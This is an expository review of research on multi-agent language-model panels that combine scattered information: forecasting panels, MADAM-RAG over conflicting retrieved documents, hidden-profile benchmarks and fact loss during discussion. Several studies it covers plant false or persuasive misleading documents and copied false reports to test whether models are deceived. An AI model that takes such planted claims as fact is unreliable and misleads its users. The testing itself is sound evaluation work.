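| Agent | First forecast | Second forecast | What it first cited |
|---|---|---|---|
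| 1 | 0.97 | 0.07 | Articles from before the summit, saying that the two would meet in Alaska |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Documents showing that the summit was over, with no new meeting planned |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.08 | Reports that the two had met on August 15 |

After the exchange, the first and third agents checked the dates in their sources and found that they all referred to the August meeting. The panel's average fell from 0.66 to 0.06, and shrinkage moved the final forecast to 0.11, for a Brier score of 0.012. In the formula above, the agents' average squared error fell from 0.628 to 0.004, while the variance of their forecasts, which measures their disagreement, fell from 0.196 to almost zero. A vote on the first answers would have been two to one for "yes", which was wrong.

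This was only partly an informational disagreement. The second agent's private documents presented the summit as a past event with nothing further planned, which could have been news to the first agent. But the third agent already knew that the summit had taken place on August 15. It had misunderstood the question and needed someone to point out that a past meeting didn't count. Both the first and third agents forecast 0.97, so a reader couldn't tell from the forecasts alone that they had gone wrong in different ways. The example also doesn't test whether either agent would have corrected itself on a second attempt alone.

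In another of the paper's examples, three agents forecast whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "nervous" on the television show *Saturday Night Live*. Two agents forecast 0.68 and 0.72, and both cited an interview in which Carpenter had recently used the word. The third forecast 0.22, arguing that any particular word is unlikely to come up in one short appearance. After reading this argument, the other two dropped to 0.28 and 0.24, and Carpenter did not say the word. Li and colleagues credit the divided evidence with giving the third agent an independent reading. But each private document goes to only one agent, and two agents cited the interview in the first round, so it must have been among the documents shared with all three. The third agent may have disagreed because of its other documents or by chance, but not because it lacked the interview.

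Dividing the documents didn't help with a market question on whether Starbucks would say "Comparable Sales" during its earnings call. The agents forecast 0.94, 0.94 and 0.96, citing results and earlier releases that used the term "Comparable Store Sales". That longer phrase did not count under the market's rules, and the answer was "no". After the exchange, the forecasts were 0.94, 0.94 and 0.93. Shrinkage reduced the final forecast to 0.62, which still gave a poor Brier score of 0.38.

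The three agents had different sets of private documents, but each set contained the same misleading phrase, and no agent compared it closely with the question. The variance between their forecasts was close to zero from the start, so there was no disagreement to indicate a problem. An agent whose only task was to check the market's rules might have helped more than another set of company documents.

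### Other tests with forecasting panels

An August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, recommends that tests of panels report how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) varied both. Its panels had either three copies of one model or one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 202 Metaculus questions, a model extracted three separate pieces of information from forecasters' comments. Either every agent received all three pieces, or each agent received a different one. The agents then read one another's forecasts and reasoning and updated their own forecasts once.

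The table shows each panel's log loss, another score for which lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the panel gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

| Panel | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, divided information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Different models, shared information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
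| Copies of one model, divided information | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| Copies of one model, shared information | 0.525 | 0.545 |

Discussion improved the mixed panels' forecasts by about 4%, though only the result with shared information was statistically significant. Panels of copies gained nothing from discussion, even when each agent held different information. This may not count against InfoDelphi, which also uses copies of one model, because pooling the information could hardly have helped. Agents that received all three pieces did not forecast significantly better than agents that received none. The agents also saw one another's probabilities, which InfoDelphi withholds.

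Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found that discussion helped panels that had no documents. Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, forecast the winners of 12 groups and 32 knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup. They had only the teams' names and their training, which ended before the tournament draw. They exchanged short chat messages until they agreed on a winner and a probability. The agreed forecasts were more accurate than the average of the agents' opening forecasts and statistically indistinguishable from Polymarket prices.

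The World Cup test did not include copies of one model. In two other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and judging scientific papers, three copies of one model did no better after discussion than the average of their first answers, while mixed panels improved.

Even so, the Gemini model alone forecast the World Cup better than the mixed panels did. Choosing it beforehand would have been hard, because it was the weakest of the three models at judging papers and at detecting sabotage by another AI agent.

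## One source document per agent

InfoDelphi's agents have half of their documents in common and can read any private document that another agent cites. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, instead gave each agent a single document that no other agent reads. They designed this procedure, MADAM-RAG, for *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches for documents about a question and adds them to a model's prompt. These searches often return documents that contradict one another.

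### From documents to an answer

All the agents are copies of one model. In the first round, each agent reads the question and its own document and writes an answer with an explanation. Another agent, the aggregator, reads these responses but not the documents. It writes a combined answer, which may list several correct answers, and explains it. In the next round, each agent reads the aggregator's text alongside its own document and keeps or revises its answer. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. According to *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026), the published code shows agents one another's full responses instead of the aggregator's summary.

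Wang and colleagues expected an agent with one short document to be less likely to overlook a detail than an agent with a long prompt. They also expected that an answer supported by only one document would still have an agent to argue for it. The weak point is the aggregator, which cannot recover anything the agents leave out of their responses.

### Three reasons why sources disagree

The paper's main example is the question of which year Michael Jordan was born in. The search has returned four documents.

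| Document | Agent's answer | What the aggregator should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biography of the basketball player, born in 1963 | 1963 | Keep it and name the person |
| 2. Biography of a scientist with the same name, born in 1956 | 1956 | Keep it and name the person |
| 3. Biography of the basketball player with a false date, 1998 | 1998 | Reject it |
| 4. Account of the player's early career, with no birth date | Unknown | Give it no vote, but use its dates as a check |

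Documents 1 and 2 are both right, because the question could refer to either of two men. More evidence about either man would not settle which year to give, so the aggregator has to recognize the ambiguity and report both years. Documents 1 and 3 give different dates for the same man, so at least one of the dates is false. Document 4 does not answer the question. These are all informational disagreements, but the aggregator needs to respond to them differently.

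The fourth document is still useful because it says Jordan won a college championship in 1982 and joined the NBA in 1984, which would be impossible for someone born in 1998. The agent with document 3 can't find this contradiction in its own text. The aggregator can find it only if the fourth agent reports those dates as well as answering "unknown".

A majority vote over the documents fails here. The years 1963, 1956 and 1998 get one vote each, and any tie-break leaves out at least one correct answer. Two more pages about the basketball player would make 1963 win and exclude 1956, which is just as correct. Two more copies of the altered biography would make 1998 win. Requiring a minimum number of documents doesn't help either, because a minimum of one lets in 1998 and a minimum of two excludes 1956.

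Wang and colleagues included this example in the aggregator's prompt, along with a sample answer, so it shows the intended behaviour but does not test it. The sample answer dismisses 1998 because it conflicts with document 1, but gives no reason to trust document 1 over document 3.

### RAMDocs

Wang and colleagues built the RAMDocs dataset to test all three kinds of conflict together. They took 500 ambiguous questions from an earlier dataset, AmbigDocs, and chose one to three correct answers for each. They used web search to find one to three passages of up to 100 words supporting each correct answer. They then added up to two false documents, made by replacing the right answer in a real passage with a plausible wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. The average question has 2.20 correct answers and 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a correct answer, 0.61 support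 a false one and 1.08 support neither.

An output counts as correct only if it contains every correct answer and no answer that only the false documents support. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs. It also covers AmbigDocs, which has ambiguity but no planted falsehoods, and FaithEval, where each question has one right answer and some documents are misleading. Astute RAG is an earlier method in which a model writes passages from memory, groups them with the retrieved ones and picks the most reliable group.

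| Model | Dataset | One agent, no documents | One agent, all documents | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | FaithEval | 26.7 | 27.3 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| | AmbigDocs | 4.3 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| | RAMDocs | 5.8 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | FaithEval | 26.4 | 38.5 | 44.6 | 57.7 |
| | AmbigDocs | 1.8 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 52.7 |
| | RAMDocs | 4.2 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
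| GPT-4o-mini | FaithEval | 31.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| | AmbigDocs | 1.0 | 51.5 | 15.0 | 63.0 |
| | RAMDocs | 2.5 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG scored highest in every row. Its lead over a single agent given all the documents was 16 to 19 points on FaithEval but only 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs. With Llama, the RAMDocs lead was nine questions out of 500, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini probably answered fewer questions than the other models, since 2.5% of 500 is not a whole number.

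MADAM-RAG also used far more computation than the single agent, which answered in one call. A typical RAMDocs question could take MADAM-RAG about 20 calls. Wang and colleagues did not test a vote among repeated answers from the single agent, or let it reconsider its answer.

### Rounds and the aggregator

Most of MADAM-RAG's improvement over a single agent seems to have come before any debate. On FaithEval with Llama, the paper credits the aggregator with 19 points and the later rounds with 5.3. Subtracting 5.3 from the final score of 43.1% leaves 37.8% after one round, compared with 27.3% for the single agent. Reading the documents separately and combining the answers once would then account for about two thirds of the improvement. The later rounds mattered much more when the experimenters removed the aggregator and simply joined the agents' responses together. Going from one round to three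 then raised accuracy by 21.1 points.

The effect of debate on RAMDocs is unclear. The paper gives a RAMDocs score of 37.8% after one round with the aggregator, which is higher than the 34.4% for the full procedure. Either the later rounds lowered accuracy, or the 37.8% belongs to FaithEval, where it fits exactly. The share of listed answers that were correct rose only from 67.4% to 68.6% over three rounds.

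Two more tests with Llama varied the number of documents supporting each answer. In the first, every question had two correct answers and no false documents. When the experimenters increased the number of documents supporting one answer from one to three, the single agent's accuracy fell by up to 8 points, and MADAM-RAG's fell less. In the second, they added up to three documents supporting the same false answer. Accuracy fell sharply for every method, though MADAM-RAG's stayed the highest. Giving each document its own agent therefore helps somewhat to preserve a correct answer that fewer documents support, but it does not stop repeated false claims from influencing the final answer.

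### One reader or many

Whether separate reading helps depends on how well the model handles several documents at once. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *To Isolate or to Score?*, had small models answer from each document separately and then took a vote, without debate. On questions with contradictory documents, Llama-3.1-8B scored 13.9% when it read them together and 50.6% when it read randomly chosen ones separately. Having three agents rate the documents first made no difference. But Qwen3-8B scored 60.8% reading them together and 58.6% reading them separately.

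Separate reading also fails when answering a question requires combining several documents. On 100 such questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 14% with all the documents and 12% with randomly chosen documents read separately. It did best, at 30%, when agents first rated the documents and the model then read the highest-rated ones together.

Korn rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini, a newer model than those in the original tests, and compared it with a single GPT-5-mini agent that read the same ten Wikipedia passages. On 921 factual questions, the single agent scored 92.0% and MADAM-RAG scored 56.6%. In 41.4% of cases, MADAM-RAG either gave several answers without choosing one or gave no answer. Korn cautions that differences from the original implementation may have contributed to the result. MADAM-RAG may also be poorly suited to questions with only one answer, because it was designed to preserve several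 valid answers.

Korn then added one false document to each search. The document described the right answer as outdated and claimed that the latest data supported a wrong one. The table shows the results for the two designs, with the shares of right answers calculated from the other categories.

| Response | One agent, all documents | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16% | 27% |
| Wrong | 73% | 2% |
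| Both answers, no choice | 11% | 52% |
| No answer | 0% | 19% |

MADAM-RAG rarely endorsed the false answer but usually failed to reject it. On questions where the single agent read both versions of the false document, the persuasive version succeeded 32 percentage points more often than the plain one. The wording made no reliable difference to MADAM-RAG, perhaps because the agent with the false document passed on its claim without the rhetoric.

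The design also depends on each agent reading its own document correctly, because no other agent can catch a misreading. *X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) tested a related procedure on Chinese and English passages derived from RAMDocs, using Qwen2.5-7B. When the passages contained set phrases such as "the answer is", the procedure scored 97% and a single call with all the passages scored 89%. On 100 questions without those phrases, the procedure scored 30% and the single call 68%. When the experimenters supplied the correct answer from each passage, the rest of the procedure made no mistakes. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a less strict design, which starts each agent with three random documents and lets the model that writes the final answer read all of the documents.

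Models from late 2026 have a similar problem with larger collections of documents. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 pairs of conflicting figures in the files of 11 legal review tasks. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 in designs with similar spending. In one, a single agent could read every file. In another, a lead agent divided the files among workers and wrote the report from their messages. The workers together found both figures in 68.7% of cases, compared with 50.2% for the single agent. But the lead's report flagged only 13.2% of the conflicts, while the single agent flagged 16.2%.

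When one worker read both conflicting figures, the panel flagged 34.2% of the conflicts and the single agent flagged 22.5% of the same ones. When different workers read them, the panel flagged 10.0% and the single agent 18.9%. MADAM-RAG's agents all know the question and therefore which fact to report, but these workers could not know that a figure would conflict with one in another worker's files. The best design let the lead read files as well as delegate, and flagged 24.2%. The study covers few tasks and gives no margins of error.

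### Copies of one source

When each agent has one document, its claims are easy to trace. If an agent answers 1998, either its document gives that year or the agent misread it. But the document itself may be wrong, and MADAM-RAG's prompt gives each agent only the document's text, with no separate information about the publisher or date. A model may know from training when a famous athlete was born, but it can't check an obscure person's birth date this way. Discarding suspicious documents can also remove useful evidence. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on RAMDocs and reports that they tended to discard too much evidence when asked to judge conflicts directly.

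Agreement between documents is also weak evidence if they copy one source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had near-copies from other outlets. The true share is probably higher, since many of the originals were not in the sample. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

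They then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. Each model read reports of a false claim about an invented person, so it could not know the answer from training. The table shows how often it accepted the claim. The note told the model that all the reports were reprints of one story.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
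| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overreacted. It accepted the claim less often than after a single report, and it also rejected true claims. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) similarly argue in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that the value of telling a model to count each source once depends on how it weighs the reports without that instruction.

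In this test, one model read all the reports. MADAM-RAG could make copies harder to recognise, because three agents given the same article would each describe it in their own words. The aggregator would then see three differently worded reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found differently worded reports more convincing than identical copies. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens in MADAM-RAG, but the possibility is a reason to look for copies before giving documents to agents.

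Metales and colleagues showed a model only one report from each group of copies. In a simulated news stream, this led four models to accept 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied lies and, on average, at most 4.2 points fewer of the truths. Their text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second test, which checked whether an article added new names, dates or figures, caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. It caught 17% of real articles that shared a source, because journalists usually add details of their own. Neither test can detect outlets that agree to publish the same lie and write their reports separately.

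## Decisions that depend on scattered facts

In MADAM-RAG, the kind of fact to look for is known in advance, but in many decisions nobody can tell which facts matter until someone puts them together. Psychologists study this problem with the hidden-profile tasks mentioned earlier, in which the shared facts favour one option but the private facts, once combined, show that another is better.

### Hidden profiles in human groups

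The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985. They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. One candidate was the best when all the facts were considered, but each student learned only a few of that candidate's strengths and all of the weaknesses, so a rival looked better to most students. The members of each group had all the facts between them, yet most groups chose a rival.

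*Twenty-five years of hidden profiles in group decision making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. They also talked much more about shared facts than about private ones.

Part of the reason is that more people can mention a shared fact. If each of four people independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four will come up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one.

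### Three ways out of a village

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts the design into HiddenBench, a test for language models. In one of its tasks, four community leaders must decide where to evacuate a village. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though there is also a driveway. On these facts, either town looks better than North Hill.

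Each agent also has one private fact.

| Agent | Private fact | What it shows in combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | With agent 2's fact, the bridge is about to flood |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water | With agent 1's fact, the same |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | With agent 4's fact, the tunnel route is blocked |
| 4 | A massive fire has blocked the supply truck | With agent 3's fact, the same |

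Together, the four facts rule out both towns and leave North Hill. No single fact rules out a town, so the facts within each pair are complementary evidence. In another version of the task, different facts show that the tunnel and both routes to North Hill are blocked, so West City is the right answer.

All four agents might choose East Town before they say anything, even though each has a fact that the others lack. A vote would then be unanimous, and a debate would have no disagreement to resolve. Initial agreement therefore doesn't show that agents have the same information.

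*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an everyday version of the two random bits described earlier. One agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each reports a 50% chance that the types match, although they could tell for certain by sharing what they know.

Chu and Shen tested three small models on a longer version, in which agents had to compare an order's requirements with a product's specifications. A formula that combined the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a program passed on the specifications themselves, a model that read them was right in all 60.

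Agents may also be unable to tell which of their facts to send. The agent that knows about the fire has this problem, because the fire matters to the decision only if the truck was heading for the tunnel. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had a table of repair decisions for different error codes, and another knew which code had come up. With messages limited to 64 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent first sent the error code, but only 74 when a program sent as many table entries as would fit. This advantage disappeared when the table was encoded more compactly, so that all of it fitted into one message.

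### The benchmark

HiddenBench has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three and adapted five from studies of people. The other 57 came from 200 candidates that GPT-4.1 wrote and a program tested on GPT-4.1 agents before any discussion. The program kept a task only if agents with all the facts were right at least 80% of the time and agents with only some of the facts were right at most 20% of the time. These 57 tasks are therefore solvable with all the facts and misleading with only some, at least for GPT-4.1.

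In the main experiment, three or four copies of one model discussed each task, taking turns to write a sentence or two. Each agent could read the shared facts, its own private fact and the earlier messages. Nobody told the agents that their facts differed. The score was the share of agents that chose the right option.

Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, panels scored an average of 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7% without discussion.

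The models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, rising from 21.7% before discussion to 67.1% after, but a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent given all the facts scored 98.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0% after discussion. GPT-5 nano did not improve, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning finished 75 points below its score with all the facts. Models that did well on the tasks when working alone did not reliably do well in a panel.

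Li and colleagues also gave their three handwritten tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for right answers.

| | Before discussion, scattered facts | After discussion | Alone, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

People did worse on the tasks than GPT-4.1 when given all the facts, but they gained more from discussion. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between performance with scattered information and performance with full information for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1. The comparison is rough because it covers only three tasks.

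### Longer talks, other prompts and more agents

On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 panels scored 10.8% after five rounds, 20.0% after ten, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty. The margins of error are too wide to establish that the last five rounds hurt performance, but more discussion clearly did not solve the problem.

Asking GPT-4.1 agents to cooperate or reason step by step made little difference to their score. Telling them that others might have different information raised it to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything they knew raised it to 46.7%. The second result is twice the usual score but well below the 73.3% scored by an agent with all the facts.

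Larger panels generally gained less from discussion. The improvement was 35 points with three agents, 25 with four, 6 with five, 20 with six and less than 1 with seven. Li and colleagues conclude that failures worsen as groups grow. But the larger panels were given different tasks, and only five tasks for each size. A larger panel also has more facts to collect. If each agent mentions its private fact with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all the facts are shared 51% of the time with three agents and 21% with seven.

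Assigning an agent to dissent helped some models and hurt another. One dissenter among four agents raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% and GPT-5 mini's from zero to 27.8%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. A dissenter can keep a panel from agreeing too early, but it can also disrupt a panel that was already sharing its facts.

### Failing to share or failing to combine

A panel can fail because its agents never mention the decisive facts, or because they mention them but draw the wrong conclusion. Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes on 18 tasks, three of their own and 15 drawn at random. In one condition, a program added everything each agent knew to that agent's first message. In another, after each round, an extra agent summarised what the others had disclosed.

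They also designed a short procedure that an ordinary panel could follow. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes. The procedure doesn't reveal that the agents have different facts.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
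|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When agents were forced to disclose their facts, both models did about as well as an agent that had all the facts from the start. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that agents can combine facts once they have them, and that they fail mainly because the facts don't get shared.

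The results for GPT-4.1 fit this conclusion well, but those for Gemini are less clear. A secretary can only repeat what agents have already said, yet adding one raised Gemini's score by 54 points, almost as much as the exchange procedure did. Unless the summaries prompted agents to reveal more, Gemini panels must often have stated enough facts and then failed to use them. Forced disclosure also puts every fact in the first round, where agents can use it more easily than a remark made partway through a long conversation. In the exchange procedure, agents both share facts and question the leading option, so the test cannot show how much each contributed.

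The scores for ordinary discussion are also surprisingly low, given that GPT-4.1 panels scored about 34% and Gemini 2.5 Flash panels 55.0% on all 65 tasks. A random choice of tasks is unlikely to explain such large differences, so the procedures may have differed in some other way. Forced disclosure would add less when compared with those higher scores, but still more than 40 points for both models.

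### Hiding dissent and choosing what to share

Agents may also fail to share a fact because they have gone along with the majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, using nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each round, an agent gave a public answer and, in response to a separate prompt, a private answer that no other agent would see. An agent counted as withholding dissent if its private answer differed from the majority's but its next public answer followed the majority.

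Their mathematical model predicts when a small minority with the right answer can grow. Let *c* be the probability that an agent withholds its dissent and *a* the probability that it then adopts the majority's answer privately as well. Let *γ* be the net rate at which agents that see dissent move towards the right answer rather than away from it. The minority grows if (1 − *c*)*γ* is greater than *ca*, which means that *c* must be below

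*c*\* = *γ*/(*γ* + *a*).

For example, if *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.55, so agents must withhold their dissent less than about 55% of the time.

The main test was a hiring decision. The shared notes contained three points in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. Most agents also had two private points for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so each saw the weaker candidate ahead by four to three. If all five agents on a panel had such notes, their combined points favoured the stronger candidate by eleven to eight. Each agent could reveal one private point per round for three rounds, which was enough for most agents to reveal all of theirs.

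The further a panel's withholding rate was above the threshold, the less the panel gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but it was unclear on questions that required several facts in sequence. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value team cohesion.

The evidence that withholding causes the failures is weaker. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to follow the majority, discussion produced almost no gain. But forcing agents to state their private answers helped only GPT-4o mini. The other three models in that test, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private.

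Models that reason before answering withheld less dissent than GPT-4o mini, but they tended to reveal notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o mini revealed the decisive notes more often and gained more from discussion, although it is a weaker model and used the notes it received less well. Switching reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. The mathematical model includes only right and wrong answers, not notes, and it underestimated how often panels recovered from a wrong majority. Those recoveries happened when agents shared private facts with the group, which suggests that agents need to state their evidence as well as their dissent.

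### Steering the conversation

One remedy is to have agents ask for the facts they lack. *Autonomous Agents for Collaborative Task under Information Asymmetry* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which each agent acts for one person and can read only that person's information. The agents plan which facts they need and request them from one another. This suits tasks where the gap is obvious, such as finding a time when two people are free. But in a hidden profile, the shared facts already seem to answer the question, so an agent may not notice that anything is missing.

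In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a program steers the conversation instead. After each message, every agent reports how probable it considers each option. The program uses these reports and the messages to estimate how uncertain the panel is, how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added evidence, and whether the panel is becoming confident too early. It then either asks the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading option or explain its view, or asks the agent that has spoken least for a new fact or a short summary of its evidence.

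Before sending a request, the program tries out the possible requests and compares how much each would improve a score for the state of the discussion. If its first choice falls too far behind the best, it picks another. A statistical guarantee limits how often this will happen. The guarantee doesn't cover the final answer, because a discussion can score well and still end in a wrong answer.

On HiddenBench, Consilience with simple fixed rules averaged 83% across 12 open-weight models. Panels that spoke in turn scored 26%, and agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them scored about 70%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of these models, scored 43.1% when agents spoke in turn and 100% with Consilience.

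It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the steering. Consilience's prompts tell each agent which facts only it can see and ask it to share relevant evidence. The original HiddenBench prompts do neither. With GPT-4.1, a prompt to share everything had doubled the score on three tasks. The check on requests seems to add little accuracy, since the fixed rules averaged 82% without it on the same 12 models. Consilience also uses many more model calls than an agent that reads all the facts and answers once, and Babu and colleagues did not give that agent equal computation.

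### Dividing the facts or adding a discussion

Most of these comparisons change two things at once, because they compare a panel that discusses scattered facts with a single agent that has all the facts and no discussion. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, added the missing condition, a panel in which every member has all the facts. Their July benchmark has 180 tasks about planning menus and allocating work.

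In the allocation tasks, three agents divide as many as ten jobs among themselves. Each agent sees its own resources and some of the team's common resources, and a leader makes the final decision after at most six rounds. The score is the plan's value as a percentage of the best possible plan's value, and a plan that exceeds the available resources scores zero. The table gives the results for agents without calculation tools.

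| Model | Panel, divided facts | One agent, all facts | Panel, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

For every model, the panel whose members each had all the facts did best, so discussion helped. Dividing the facts among the members lowered the panel's score by 5 to 34 points. With GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1 mini, several rounds of discussion helped enough that the panel with divided facts still scored higher than a single agent with all the facts. However, the single agent decided in one step and might also have done better with a chance to reconsider. All the models ran with their internal reasoning switched off.

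How much dividing the facts hurts performance also depends on what the agents have to communicate. In a menu task with exact figures, two GPT-5.1 agents scored 95.6, and one agent with all the facts scored 96.7. With incomplete verbal descriptions of the guests' tastes instead, the pair scored 56.0 and the single agent 90.7. These tasks have no shared facts designed to mislead, so panels can lose information even without a hidden profile.

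### Results from a newer model

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on all 65 HiddenBench tasks in November. Panels of this model did much better than panels of most of the original 15 models, and their score depended heavily on what the agents sent to one another.

| What the agents exchanged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Free messages on a common board | 36.9% |
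| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% |
| The same, three rounds and a hint that the facts are split | 84.1% |
| Everyone's facts, with comments | 88.1% |
| Private facts only | 95.9% |
| *One agent with all the facts and an equal budget* | *94.2%* |

Agents that passed on only their private facts did slightly better than one agent that had all the facts and could write as many tokens as the whole panel. The difference was about one task, so it's safer to treat the two as equal. Adding comments to the facts lowered accuracy, because some comments contained arguments that misled even agents that had all the facts. Exchanging facts also used fewer tokens than two rounds of debate.

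This procedure nearly forces agents to disclose their private information. It works well on HiddenBench partly because each agent usually has a single short private fact. For longer material, InfoDelphi partly addresses the problem by automatically sharing cited documents, but an agent must still recognise that a document is worth citing.

When agents have too much material to pass on to one another, someone has to organise who reads what. He and colleagues gave four agents a document collection too large for any one of them to read in full. When the agents chose their own documents, they often opened the same ones, and the panel scored 20.0%. When three agents each read a separate part and the fourth combined their findings, the panel scored 93.0%.

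Training can also teach agents to pool facts. He and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3.5-9B over five rounds, using messages from its own panels and keeping only those that passed an automatic check. Accuracy on 200 new hidden-profile tasks rose from 50.9% to 88.6%. This probably overstates the gain, because the researchers also used these tasks to help select the best version after each round. But a trained agent working alone still got fewer than 18% of the tasks right, so the improvement came mainly from how the agents shared and combined their facts.

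## How facts disappear during discussion

Agents in hidden-profile tasks often fail to mention their private facts, and even the facts they do mention can later drop out of the discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed individual facts through three rounds of discussion to see how many remained.

Wan and colleagues' method, DelibTrace, uses contested yes-or-no questions. They took the 710 ethical cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing cases that had divided the forum's readers. The 1,044 news issues come from articles that GPT-5 rated likely to cause controversy.

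### From a text to a set of facts

GPT-5 splits each background text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each make one checkable claim. It then merges overlapping facts, removes minor ones, and marks a fact as important if it could influence the answer. Ethical cases have an average of 11.8 facts, 7.6 of them important, and news issues have an average of 15.8, 8.2 of them important. Finally, GPT-5 sorts the facts into four incomplete sets, which may overlap but together contain every fact.

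In one case, a woman and her boyfriend have each paid about $1,000 for a trip abroad. His passport expired in May 2018, and she has reminded him several times to renew it. She now plans to stop reminding him and to travel alone if he misses the deadline. The question is whether she is wrong.

Each agent receives one set of facts and an assigned answer, yes or no. It writes a post that defends the answer and mentions all its facts. In each of the next three rounds, it reads its own last post and those of other agents, then writes an updated paragraph. The prompt includes an instruction to keep its known facts as far as possible but does not list them again. In a full exchange, every agent reads all the others. In a chain, an agent reads only its immediate neighbours, and in a tree, it reads the agent above it and up to two below.

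After each round, GPT-5 lists the facts that each post states or implies. The panel's retention is the share of all facts that at least one agent still mentions. A second score, the Jaccard index, compares each agent's post with the facts it started with:

agent's retention = facts both assigned and mentioned / facts either assigned or mentioned.

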